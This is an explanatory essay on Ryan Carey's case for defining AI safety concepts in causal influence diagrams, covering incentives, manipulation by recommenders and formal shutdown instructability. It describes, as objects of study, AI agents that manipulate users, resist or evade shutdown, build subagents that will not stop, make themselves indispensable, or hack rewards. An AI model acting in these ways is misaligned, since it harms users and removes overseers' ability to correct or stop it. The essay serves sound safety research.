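# Ryan Carey's case for formal definitions in AI safety research

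## What Carey argues and the causal models he uses

AI safety research takes much of its vocabulary from ordinary speech. Researchers want AI systems to stay under human control, to avoid manipulating their users, and to be corrigible. A corrigible system accepts or assists human correction, including shutdown, without manipulating the people correcting it. Researchers who formalize these ideas try to replace the ordinary words with mathematical conditions that a system either meets or fails. Ryan Carey argues that they should state these conditions in causal models of an agent's decisions, which represent what the agent can influence and what influences it.

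Carey wrote his Oxford doctorate in statistics on the subject. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, where he was then based, he and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded a working group in late 2020 to study incentives with causal models and apply the results to AI safety. Carey's profile at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, now lists him as a Research Manager there, with interests in safety theory and measuring AI progress.

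Carey makes his case across several works rather than in one manifesto. The fullest statement under his name alone is his thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), and he wrote most of the rest with Everitt and others. His forum comments add little to the case. In a 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong, posted as RyanCarey, he doubted how much altruistic good people outside the frontier labs do by taking on the same kinds of safety work as the labs, but he did not mention formal work.

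### From fairness to controllability

The thesis starts from the problem that designers often can't write an objective that exactly captures success at an open-ended task, so they give the system an imperfect one. One agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* kept collecting power-ups for points and never finished the course. A similarly flawed objective could lead a more capable system to do serious damage, and in the extreme case the system would have an incentive to ignore a shutdown instruction or to stop anyone from giving it. Carey grants that experts disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic danger. He thinks agreement will be hard to reach because the case for the risk depends on speculation about future systems.

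Carey cites research on fair algorithms as a precedent for making progress anyway. Early fairness criteria were statistical. For a program that predicts who will repay a loan, independence requires that the prediction be statistically unrelated to a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Separation requires this only among people with the same true outcome, so that the groups have equal rates of false positives. Sufficiency requires that people who receive the same prediction be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. Once researchers had written these criteria down, they could prove that separation and sufficiency cannot both hold when the groups differ on average and the predictor makes mistakes.

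Causal criteria came later. A prediction is counterfactually fair if changing a person's group would not have changed it, given the other information about that person. This criterion proved too blunt in some cases. Berkeley rejected female applicants more often than male applicants, and gender had a causal effect on the result through the choice of department, because women more often applied to departments that admitted few people. Silvia Chiappa argued in 2019 that the college is not being unfair when gender affects admission by this route, so a good measure should count only the effect of gender along other routes. Because her criterion was so precise, other researchers were able to design prediction algorithms that satisfy it.

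Carey then applies the same approach to control. When people say that an overseer controls a system, he reasons, they presumably mean that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what the system does. Control thus requires a variable to affect the decision, whereas fairness requires that a certain variable not affect it. If researchers could specify fairness in causal terms, they may be able to specify control that way too. Carey sees several uses for such a specification. Designers could build systems to meet it. Theorists could check whether any system could meet it in plausible environments, to learn whether controllable AI is possible or likely, which bears directly on the dispute he began with. Researchers could also compare it with the fairness criteria to look for general principles of safe design.

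Carey presents this analogy more as a question worth pursuing than as a deduction. Control has a causal side, but it may not be possible to capture the rest of it in a formula. For example, an agent may respond perfectly to instructions that it first talked its overseer into giving. Fairness also looks easier to formalize, since a loan predictor has a fixed list of inputs and one output, while a model of control has to include the human and what the human knows. Even so, fairness research ended with several conflicting definitions rather than an agreed one, though the conflict could only be proved because the criteria were precise.

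### Four gaps in the study of corrigibility

Corrigibility is the idea that Carey most wants to treat this way. Nate Soares and colleagues described it informally in 2015, and several research agendas adopted it as a goal. Eight years later Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, wrote that the field still lacked:

- a general framework in which to study corrigibility
- a formal definition of what it means
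- a rigorous account of why it matters
- an algorithm that achieves it

The later items depend on the earlier ones. Nobody can prove that corrigibility protects people, or tell whether an algorithm achieves it, until someone has defined it. Several groups had already proposed algorithms, and Carey and Everitt reproduce a small example in which each one fails.

Their own answer covers only shutdown, where the single instruction is either "stop" or "carry on". They expect this case to be the key to the general one, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. They offer a general model of the shutdown problem, a formal variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability, a proof that agents with this property benefit the human, and one new algorithm. They say the algorithm's usefulness depends on whether anyone can approximate the value-laden concepts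 it uses.

### Three claims of different strength

Carey does not separate them, but his case contains three claims that need different evidence.

Carey's most modest claim is that definitions let researchers compare proposals. *Human Control* is decent evidence for this by itself, because it takes earlier methods that different people devised in different notations, puts them into one kind of model, and shows where each goes wrong. A critic could reject every definition in the paper and still find the comparison useful.

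A bolder claim is that formal definitions make it possible to prove guarantees. Carey and Everitt also support this claim, by proving that if an agent meets their conditions, the human's expected utility is at least neutral. The theorem is about a model, so it applies to an actual system only if the model describes that system and the system meets the conditions, and mathematics alone cannot establish either.

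Carey's boldest claim is that engineers can build the definitions into real systems. His thesis refers to "specifications for future agent designs", but he describes his approach as conceptual and theoretical and reports no AI experiments. *MONA* (2025) provides some support for the claim. It presents a training method meant to reduce multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to collect reward in a way its designers did not intend. The paper uses a theorem by Everitt, Carey and colleagues to show that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner does. This applies the definition of such an incentive to the analysis of a practical method, but does not make it a component of the trained agent.

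### The same case from Carey's colleagues

The Causal Incentives Working Group argues similarly. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain that they are developing a formal theory of incentives because training shapes incentives "in subtle and surprising ways", and because agents may come to avoid correction, manipulate users or interfere with their own learning. The group says its purpose is to design safe and fair AI algorithms, and the thesis also starts from safety and fairness together.

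In June 2023 Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, with Carey among the eight authors, set out a more ambitious version of the case. They argue that people want agents that influence the world in good ways and respond appropriately to instructions, and that both influence and response are causal ideas. Many other concepts also build on causality. Intention concerns the causes of an action, while manipulation and deception concern how someone influenced another person's actions or beliefs. Agency is causal too, since a goal-directed system is one whose goals cause its behaviour. They hope that designers will see more clearly which agents are possible and which configurations to avoid, and that regulators will learn what to look for and what should count as sufficient evidence of safety. They want a whole theory of agency, whereas Carey's thesis covers only incentives, and mostly control.

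Researchers think causal methods might help AI safety in ways other than supplying definitions, such as predicting how a system will act in conditions unlike its training, designing better experiments to evaluate it, or finding the internal representations that drive its behaviour. Most of the properties people want from AI, such as corrigibility, robustness, intelligibility and honesty, are hard to define formally. Fairness, harm and incentives already have definitions in terms of counterfactuals, which is some reason to try the same approach on the others, though it remains unclear whether causal notions will fit every property that matters for safety. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a recent attempt, uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

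### How the causal models work

Carey explains his models with a garden sprinkler, and the example is worth following closely because the later definitions use all of its parts. A sprinkler *S* is on or off, and the grass *H* is healthy or not. Over many days the combinations occur with these probabilities:

| | Grass unhealthy | Grass healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler off | 45% | 5% |
| Sprinkler on | 5% | 45% |

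The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three kinds of question about such a case. An associational question concerns what one observation suggests about another. For example, someone who sees healthy grass can conclude from the table alone that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

An interventional question is about what happens when someone sets a variable to a value from outside, written do(*X* = *x*). If a gardener lays healthy turf, do(*H* = 1), this doesn't affect the sprinkler, so the chance that the sprinkler is on stays at 50%, even though *seeing* healthy grass would have raised it to 90%. Turning the sprinkler on, do(*S* = 1), does affect the grass, which is then healthy 90% of the time. Answering these questions requires both the table and the direction of the arrow, *S* → *H*.

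Counterfactual questions are harder. The grass is healthy today; would it be healthy if the sprinkler were turned on? The answer depends on why the grass is as it is, so the model needs background variables for the hidden circumstances and a function that fixes each ordinary variable from its causes. Pearl calls this a structural causal model. Suppose that 90% of lawns need water to be healthy, while the other 10% are healthy only when dry. The calculation then has three steps:

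1. Update the background variables on what was seen. Given healthy grass, there is a 90% chance that the lawn needs water and the sprinkler is on, and a 10% chance that the lawn prefers to be dry and the sprinkler is off.
2. Intervene by setting the sprinkler to "on".
3. Work out the result. The lawns that need water stay healthy and the others do not, so the answer is 90%.

Suppose instead that 10% of lawns are always healthy, 10% never are, and 80% need water. (Carey gives 5%, 5% and 90%, which do not quite reproduce the table.) Every observation and every intervention on the sprinkler or the grass gives the same probabilities as before. But seeing healthy grass now rules out the lawns that are never healthy, and all the others are healthy when watered, so the counterfactual probability is 100%.

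No experiment on sprinkler and grass could distinguish these two models, and some statisticians object to counterfactual quantities for this reason. Carey acknowledges the criticism and says he cannot always avoid such quantities. The standard definitions of harm and blame use them, as does the route-by-route measure of fairness from the Berkeley case. The data can often at least set upper and lower bounds on these quantities.

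To bring in an agent, Carey hands the sprinkler to one and adds a utility *U* that equals 1 when the grass is healthy and 0 when it is not:

*S* (decision) → *H* (healthy grass) → *U* (utility)

This graph is a causal influence diagram. An arrow into an ordinary variable or a utility represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides, and DeepMind (2022) draws these arrows dashed to distinguish them from causal arrows. Adding the functions and the probabilities of the background variables turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model. This model specifies everything except how the agent decides.

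The policy, which is the rule by which the agent chooses its decisions from what it observes, fills that space. This agent observes nothing, so its policy is either "on" or "off". With the first set of lawns, "on" gives an expected utility of 0.9 and "off" gives 0.1, so "on" is optimal. If the agent had a sensor that detected which kind of lawn it had, the diagram would gain an arrow from the sensor to *S*, the policy could be "water only the lawns that need it", and expected utility would rise to 1.

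Once a policy is specified, every variable has a function, and the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model in which all three of Pearl's questions have answers. Carey and Everitt define an intervention do(*V* = *v*) as replacing the function for *V* with the constant *v* and leaving the other functions unchanged. A researcher studying control can therefore impose a shutdown request on the model and compute what the agent would do, even if the agent's policy ensures that the human never makes one.

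Carey also considers game theory's models of agents. His main objection concerns game trees, whose branches can contain different variables. If *Y* does not exist in some branch, the probability of *Y* after an intervention on *X* may have no definite value. Theorists can modify the trees to avoid this, but the trees then lose the compactness that makes diagrams useful.

That compactness sometimes lets a researcher answer a question from a diagram without any numbers. In the graph *O* → *D* → *U*, an agent sees *O*, takes a decision *D* and receives utility *U*. Since *O* affects *U* only through *D*, the agent can ignore *O* and do just as well, whatever the functions and probabilities are. Carey calls a rule for reading such facts off the graph a graphical criterion. It is sound if it never rules out something that could occur, and complete if it rules out everything that can be ruled out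 from the graph alone.

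## Defining incentives and manipulation

Carey and his colleagues use such criteria to work out what an objective rewards an agent for doing, and they rely on two examples. In one, a university wants a program to predict applicants' grades accurately without treating people differently by race or gender. In the other, a recommender picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used these examples in *Agent Incentives* to define response incentives and instrumental control incentives. Carey and four co-authors added impact incentives in a longer version of the paper, which is a chapter of his thesis.

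### What the agent responds to

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that intervening on the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. The agent doesn't have to observe the variable. In the grade example, the predictor sees only an applicant's gender and high school, but race affects which high school the applicant attends, the school affects their education, and their education affects their university grade.

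The predictor is given each applicant's gender, but gender has no effect on grades in this imagined group of students, so an accurate predictor can ignore it and gender has no response incentive. The school is informative, so an optimal predictor uses it, and its prediction would change if a different race had led the applicant to a different school. Race can therefore have a response incentive even though the predictor is not given it. A researcher can identify response incentives from the graph by deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that carry no useful information, then checking whether a path still leads from the variable to the decision.

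Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race. But race then becomes worth knowing, so if a correlate of race ends up in the inputs, the predictor will gain by using it. By contrast, designers want an agent to have an incentive to respond to a shutdown button.

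### What the agent gains by influencing

An instrumental control incentive concerns the agent's influence on the world. Write *W*(*d*) for the value that a variable *W* would take if the agent made decision *d*. Given what the agent observes, *o*, it has a control incentive on *W* if some *d* exists for which every optimal policy satisfies

E[*U* | *o*, do(*W* = *W*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U* | *o*]

The right side is the ordinary expected utility of an optimal policy. On the left, the agent still behaves optimally, but *W* takes the value it would have had under *d*. Everitt, Fox, Carey and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through *W* and one that affects it in every other way. There is a control incentive on *W* if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

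The recommender's posts influence the user's opinions, which influence clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, for example, the recommender can gain by posting things that stir up emotion, so it can have a control incentive on the influenced opinions. It has no control incentive on the user's original opinions because no post can change them, even though it would benefit from choosing those too. The grade predictor has no control incentive on race or schooling for the same reason, since its prediction affects only its own accuracy score.

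The graphical criterion for a control incentive on a variable *W* is a directed path from the decision through *W* to utility, *D* → *W* → *U*, possibly with other variables in between. Without such a path, either the decision doesn't affect *W* or *W* doesn't affect utility, so there can be no incentive. The criterion is also complete for single decisions, so for any graph that has the path, some choice of functions produces the incentive. In the proof, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, and holding *W* at the value it would have had if the decision were 0 reduces utility to 0.

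Completeness does not mean that every path comes with an incentive, and Carey says it is still unknown how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one.

When an agent makes several decisions, an incentive can also depend on what it does in the others. Suppose a lock opens on the combination 9, 9. An agent that enters 9 first has a control incentive on the second digit, but if it enters 8 first, the second digit no longer matters. Carey's criteria can still rule incentives out in such cases, but he proves completeness only for single decisions.

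### Why the arrows must be causal

An appendix to the thesis gives two models that produce the same data but different incentives. In both, the decision *D* is 0 or 1, and *W* = *D*. In one model *U* = *W* + *D*, and in the other *U* = 2*D*.

| | *U* = *W* + *D* | *U* = 2*D* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses *D* = 0 | *W* = 0, *U* = 0 | *W* = 0, *U* = 0 |
| Agent chooses *D* = 1 | *W* = 1, *U* = 2 | *W* = 1, *U* = 2 |
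| Agent chooses *D* = 1, but *W* stays at 0 | *U* = 1 | *U* = 2 |

The best choice in both models is *D* = 1, giving a utility of 2. Watching the agent, or even making it switch policies, would produce the same data in both. The bottom row shows the test for a control incentive, which holds *W* at the value it would have had under *D* = 0. Utility falls to 1 in the model where *W* contributes to it and stays at 2 in the other, so there is a control incentive on *W* only when *U* = *W* + *D*.

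Under some older definitions of a causal influence diagram, the graph without the arrow *W* → *U* could describe either situation. That graph would hide the incentive, so Carey requires every arrow to be causal. An experiment could distinguish these two situations, unlike the two kinds of lawn, but the experimenter would have to change *W* separately from *D*. A company with a recommender usually has records of posts and clicks, but would find it much harder to change a user's opinions while keeping the posts the same.

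### Side effects and intent

An agent may also change things that don't contribute to its utility. Impact incentives cover these side effects as well as useful influence. To apply the definition, a researcher picks a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on *W* if every optimal policy moves *W* further than the threshold from its baseline value in some circumstances. The graph must have paths from the decision to both *W* and utility, but *W* need not be on a path to utility.

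Intent is closer to a control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because guaranteeing its destruction wouldn't change his mind. In general, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that action just as good. If the agent has several reasons, the outcome must belong to a minimal set of outcomes that together have this effect.

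Carey calls this additive intent and also defines a subtractive version. Under the subtractive version, an agent intends to influence a variable if its chosen policy would do as badly as the alternative without that influence. A control incentive requires only that utility change at all. Intent also depends on the agent's beliefs, whereas a control incentive depends on how the world works. All three share the same graphical criterion, so the arrows alone are not enough to distinguish them.

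Numbers can. Suppose that political posts make a user's opinions more extreme, and that other posts leave opinions alone and get clicks 40% of the time whatever the user thinks. Here are three possible users:

| User | Clicks on political posts, opinions shifted | Clicks on political posts, opinions unchanged | What the recommender has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 60% | Impact incentive only |
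| Ben | 70% | 60% | Control incentive as well |
| Cal | 70% | 30% | Subtractive intent as well |

The recommender does best by showing all three users political posts, and all three end up with more extreme opinions. Ann would have clicked just as often with her old opinions, so the change is a side effect. With Ben, the recommender gains from the shift but would have chosen political posts anyway. With Cal, the posts are worth showing only because they change his opinions. Most people would probably call this manipulation, but under the additive definition the recommender doesn't intend to shift Cal's opinions, because he would still click on other posts only 40% of the time after the shift. Carey's subtractive version handles Cal's case better.

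### How much of manipulation this captures

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that they draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They use control incentives for the first, but argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on an incentive because it has too little data or capacity. A system can also manipulate without any incentive, in principle even by chance. More realistically, a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet, in which case the problem comes from the training data rather than the objective.

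The definition of a control incentive is also too broad. A program that orders maths exercises to improve students' results has a control incentive on what the students believe about maths, and would be useless without one. Carroll and colleagues would exclude it by considering covertness and harm. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but does not agree. But people can be unaware of many things about an AI system, and it is unclear which of them should count towards covertness. Deciding which changes of opinion are harmful is a political question that researchers can't answer with a causal diagram.

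Ann's case is the hardest for the formal definitions. Her recommender has no control incentive on her opinions and no intent to change them, so by those definitions it does not manipulate her. This fits ordinary usage fairly well, since people don't usually call an accident manipulation. But Ann is no better off than Cal, and a regulator may care more about what happens to users than about why. The legal analysis *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers whether foreseeable harm could replace intention, as it does in negligence, and that standard could cover Ann.

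The line between Ann and Ben also depends partly on how someone draws the diagram. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the reward as the system's utility, the future state of the world lies on the path to that utility and can have a control incentive. If the modeller treats the estimate as the utility, the same future state becomes a side effect. The physical system is the same in both cases, and its influence on the future may be just as finely tuned to its objective. Carey says this needs more research. It is a serious problem for using the definition in audits, because a company could choose a diagram that shows no control incentive for its recommender.

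### Training a recommender to ignore a route

In his thesis, Carey calls the application of this work to AI design a partial success so far, and path-specific objectives are one of his examples. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) define delicate state as parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. They train the agent as if its actions had no effect on beliefs, rather than rewarding it for the right ones. To do this, they replace the delicate variable during training with an estimate of how it would have developed naturally. This removes the path from the decision through that variable to utility, which also removes the control incentive.

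In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will keep blocking the short way, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

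They also tested the method in a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, running 2,000 training steps for each of 100 random seeds. The system earned a reward of 1 per click. Users who clicked became more loyal, and every user became more interested in whatever they were shown. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence loyalty. They tried three estimates of natural preferences: the user's starting preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a simple rule for gradual change. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, without meaningful loss of accuracy and with less than 15% extra training time.

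But preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation makes them like it more. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Of the three users above, the method would protect only Cal. Ann and Ben would click on political posts more than on others even if their opinions stayed the same, so the recommender would keep showing them political posts and their opinions would still shift.

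For cases like theirs, Carey suggests an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for moving opinions away from a baseline. This gives the agent a control incentive on opinions, because it gains by keeping them close to that baseline. He prefers path-specific objectives when users should be free to develop new interests, and impact measures when designers have a clear idea of how the variable should behave.

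Both methods need someone to decide what would have happened without the agent. Carroll and colleagues ask what the absence of a recommender means, since it could be random posts, a competitor's product or no platform at all. A user might also have become more polarized without the system. Over more than one time step, designers can't determine the path-specific effect from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

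### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Ward and colleagues, who do not include Carey, tried to detect a system's intent from its behaviour alone. Their test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with their definition of intent if the system adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when that benefits it.

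They first applied the test to earlier experiments with *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course and passed the test.

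*The Reasons that Agents Act* also reports demonstrations with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the paper's test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped giving hints once the user had said "banana", but not when the user said "apple".

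The test gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. Testing language models through prompts generally has this problem, and a handful of conversations can't show how often it arises.

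### Later attempts

More recent work uses the diagrams and the idea of incentives in other ways. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its task, consults it before acting and revises it as it learns more. People can then check how the agent represents its decision, but the diagram is a reasoning aid, not a standard that the agent must meet.

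*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tests frontier models on six tasks under varying incentives. The incentive changed the models' behaviour in a bargaining task and a committee task, where it was part of the task's structure, with average slopes of 0.250 and 0.181. It had no effect in an email-sorting task, as the researchers had predicted. They conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt is not enough to make a model act on it. This fits Carey's definition, in which an incentive depends on how a decision leads to utility and not on what anyone tells the agent.

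*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis by Everitt, Carey and their colleagues descriptive, because it uses a causal graph to work out which incentives an agent already has. The paper instead proposes a mechanism for installing incentives in a running agent and measuring whether its behaviour changes.

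## Defining corrigibility and human control

Removing an agent's incentive to influence people does not guarantee that they can stop it. For that, researchers look to corrigibility, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, defined informally in four parts. A corrigible agent:

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them
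3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the damage
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents

Carey and Everitt wanted a definition close to this one but precise enough for proofs. According to Carey's thesis, he proposed the definition they settled on, the proof that it benefits people, and the examples in which earlier algorithms do not satisfy it.

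### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt model shutdown with a causal influence diagram that contains this path, possibly with other variables in between:

*D*₁ → *H* → *D*₂ → *S* → *U*

The agent's first decision, *D*₁, can influence the human's request *H*, which is 0 for "shut down" and 1 for "carry on". The agent then makes a second decision, *D*₂, which affects whether it shuts down (*S* = 0) or keeps running (*S* = 1). *U* is the human's utility, with 0 as the neutral level. A policy is beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0.

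The model separates *D*₂ from *S* because an agent may try to shut down and fail. For example, if it has already created other agents that keep working, *S* stays at 1 whatever it decides. The separation also lets the model represent a human unplugging the agent, in which case *H* determines *S* directly. The model has only one request, but a researcher can apply the model again at each later moment, with *D*₁ standing for everything the agent has done so far.

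The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users like the conversation (*L* = 1) and half dislike it (*L* = 0). The chatbot chooses whether to manipulate the user (*M* = 1) and, after seeing the request, whether to keep running (*O* = 1). The other variables follow from these:

- *H* = *M* ⊕ *L*, so users ask for what they want if the chatbot leaves them alone, and for the opposite if it manipulates them
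- *S* = *O*, so the chatbot can always shut down if it chooses to
- *U* = *S*(2*L* − 1), so continuing is worth 1 to a user who likes the conversation and −1 to one who dislikes it, and shutdown is worth 0 to both

### Three conditions

An agent with policy π is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

**Obedience** requires that P^π(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, meaning that the agent and any subagents shut down if an intervention sets *H* to a shutdown request. Without the intervention, a chatbot that always talks its users out of requesting shutdown would count as obedient, because it never disobeys an actual request. Carey and Everitt call an agent weakly shutdown instructable if it meets the other conditions but obeys only actual requests.

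**Vigilance** requires the human to request shutdown whenever, given what they know, leaving the agent running is worse in expectation than shutting it down. Formally, if E^π[*U* | pa^H] < E^π[*U*_{S=0} | pa^H], then *H* = 0, where pa^H is what the human knows when making the request and *U*_{S=0} is the utility they would get if the agent shut down. The human may also request shutdown when they don't need to. The agent must ensure that this condition holds with probability 1.

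**Caution:** E^π[*U*_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off than neutral, in expectation.

The chatbot has four simple policies, and working them out shows what the first two conditions do:

| What the chatbot does | Utility if the user dislikes the chat | Utility if the user likes it | Average | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | None |
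| Manipulates the user and obeys | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | Vigilance |
| Leaves the user alone and does the opposite | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | Obedience |
| Manipulates the user and does the opposite | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | Obedience |

All four are cautious, because shutdown always gives 0. Caution fails if the chatbot persuades a user to let it handle all their bills, so that keeping it now leaves the user with −3 and losing it would leave them with −5. The chatbot would obey if asked to stop, but a vigilant user keeps it because it has made itself indispensable.

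The proof that a shutdown instructable agent always benefits the human considers two cases. If running would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop and it obeys, so the human gets the shutdown utility. Otherwise, running is at least as good as shutdown. On average, then, the human does at least as well as if the agent had shut down, and caution ensures that the average utility of shutdown is at least 0.

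*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) points out that the converse does not hold. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the chatbot manipulates and disobeys, but its users still average 1/2.

### Why instructions matter

That chatbot's two faults cancel out because it knows how manipulation distorts the user's request, so it can work out what the user really wants and do that. Carey and Everitt call such an agent shutdown aligned, meaning that it shuts down whenever running would be worse for the human, whether or not anyone told it to. Every shutdown instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, and shutdown alignment with caution guarantees benefit. Alignment also doesn't need the constant supervision that instructions require, so it may look like the better goal.

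Carey and Everitt's answer concerns what would happen if the human changed their mind. Alexander Turner had suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because such systems don't get in their way, whatever they turn out to want. He called this non-obstruction, and Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to get it. To formalise the idea, Carey and Everitt hold the agent's policy fixed and change the human's utility function and the way the human makes requests. The agent is non-obstructive, for a given set of such changes, if after each one

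E^π[*U*] ≥ E^π[*U*_{S=0}]

The sign allows equality, so an agent that always shuts down obstructs nobody.

Now suppose that the chatbot's users want it to obey, with a utility of 1 when it does as they say and −1 when it doesn't. (Carey and Everitt don't state these values, but the values reproduce their published results.) The chatbot that manipulates its users and always does the opposite of what they say gives them −1. Shutting it down would match half of their requests, for an average utility of 0, so this chatbot is obstructive. The chatbot that obeys its users without manipulating them gives them 1.

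The general theorem is that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. One direction follows by the same argument as the proof of benefit. Obedience concerns how the agent reacts to a request, so it still holds if the human's values change. If vigilance also still holds, the human does at least as well as under shutdown.

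For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that breaks one of the conditions and construct a human who is harmed as a result. If the agent would ignore a request in some rare situation, they imagine someone who makes that request in that situation and would be extremely harmed by disobedience. However unlikely the situation, a large enough harm makes the agent worse than shutdown. They treat lapses in vigilance the same way, so both conditions must hold with probability 1.

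This only partly confirms Dennis's conjecture. Caution plays no role in the theorem, so the chatbot that took over its user's bills is non-obstructive. The theorem also covers only changes that preserve vigilance, which excludes some realistic cases, since someone who comes to dislike a chatbot may also pay less attention to it. Still, the theorem gives a clear reason to prefer instructions. If every shutdown aligned agent is non-obstructive under a set of changes, then every shutdown instructable agent is too, and the chatbot example shows that the converse is false.

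Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious, shutdown aligned agent must be weakly shutdown instructable if it controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down every time, and can't rule out that shutdown is best when the human asks for it or has lost vigilance. This result doesn't apply to the manipulative chatbot, because it can decode the distorted request with certainty. An agent that was less sure how its manipulation worked would have to avoid manipulating the user and heed their request.

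### Testing earlier algorithms

With a definition in hand, Carey and Everitt could ask when existing algorithms meet it. *Utility indifference* pays the agent for being told to shut down. Write *R*_N for its normal reward and *R*_S for its reward for shutting down. A shutdown request then brings a compensation of

E[*R*_N | *H* = 1] − E[*R*_S | *H* = 0]

If the agent expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, it gets an extra 8 when asked to shut down, so it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding the request. But it makes its first decision as if the request will never come, so it has no reason to maintain a shutdown button or to build only subagents that will stop when told. Carey and Everitt show that the agent is weakly shutdown instructable if, among other conditions, it can still obey a shutdown request no matter what it did earlier, and its indifference is enough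 to keep the human vigilant.

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes the problem with preparation. The agent maximises

E[*R*_N | do(*H* = 1)] + E[*R*_S | do(*H* = 0)]

A causally indifferent agent plans both for a request to shut down and for a request to continue, but ignores its own influence on which one it receives, much as a path-specific objective ignores the effects along a particular causal path. Because it plans to be able to stop, it avoids creating subagents that won't stop. It can be fully shutdown instructable, but only if it leaves the human vigilant.

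An example in the paper's appendix shows why that assumption can fail. The agent earns a bonus for manipulating people, and the manipulation happens to stop half of those who want a shutdown from asking for one. Both indifference methods choose to manipulate. They do it for the bonus, and the missing requests are a side effect, like the change in Ann's opinions. If running is worth 1 to people who want the agent and −3 to people who don't, the average is −1/4, compared with 1/2 if the agent leaves people alone and obeys. (These values give the published result of −1/4; the functions printed in the appendix do not.)

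In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, the agent tries to maximise the human's own utility, which it must infer from the human's behaviour. It therefore treats a shutdown request as evidence that shutdown is best. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the key insight of the early work was that an agent will permit intervention only if it is uncertain about its utility function and treats the human's action as information about it. An agent with less to learn from the human has less reason to defer. *The Oversight Game* also cites a later result in which private information leads even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related finding by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do better for them than one that follows their literal instructions.

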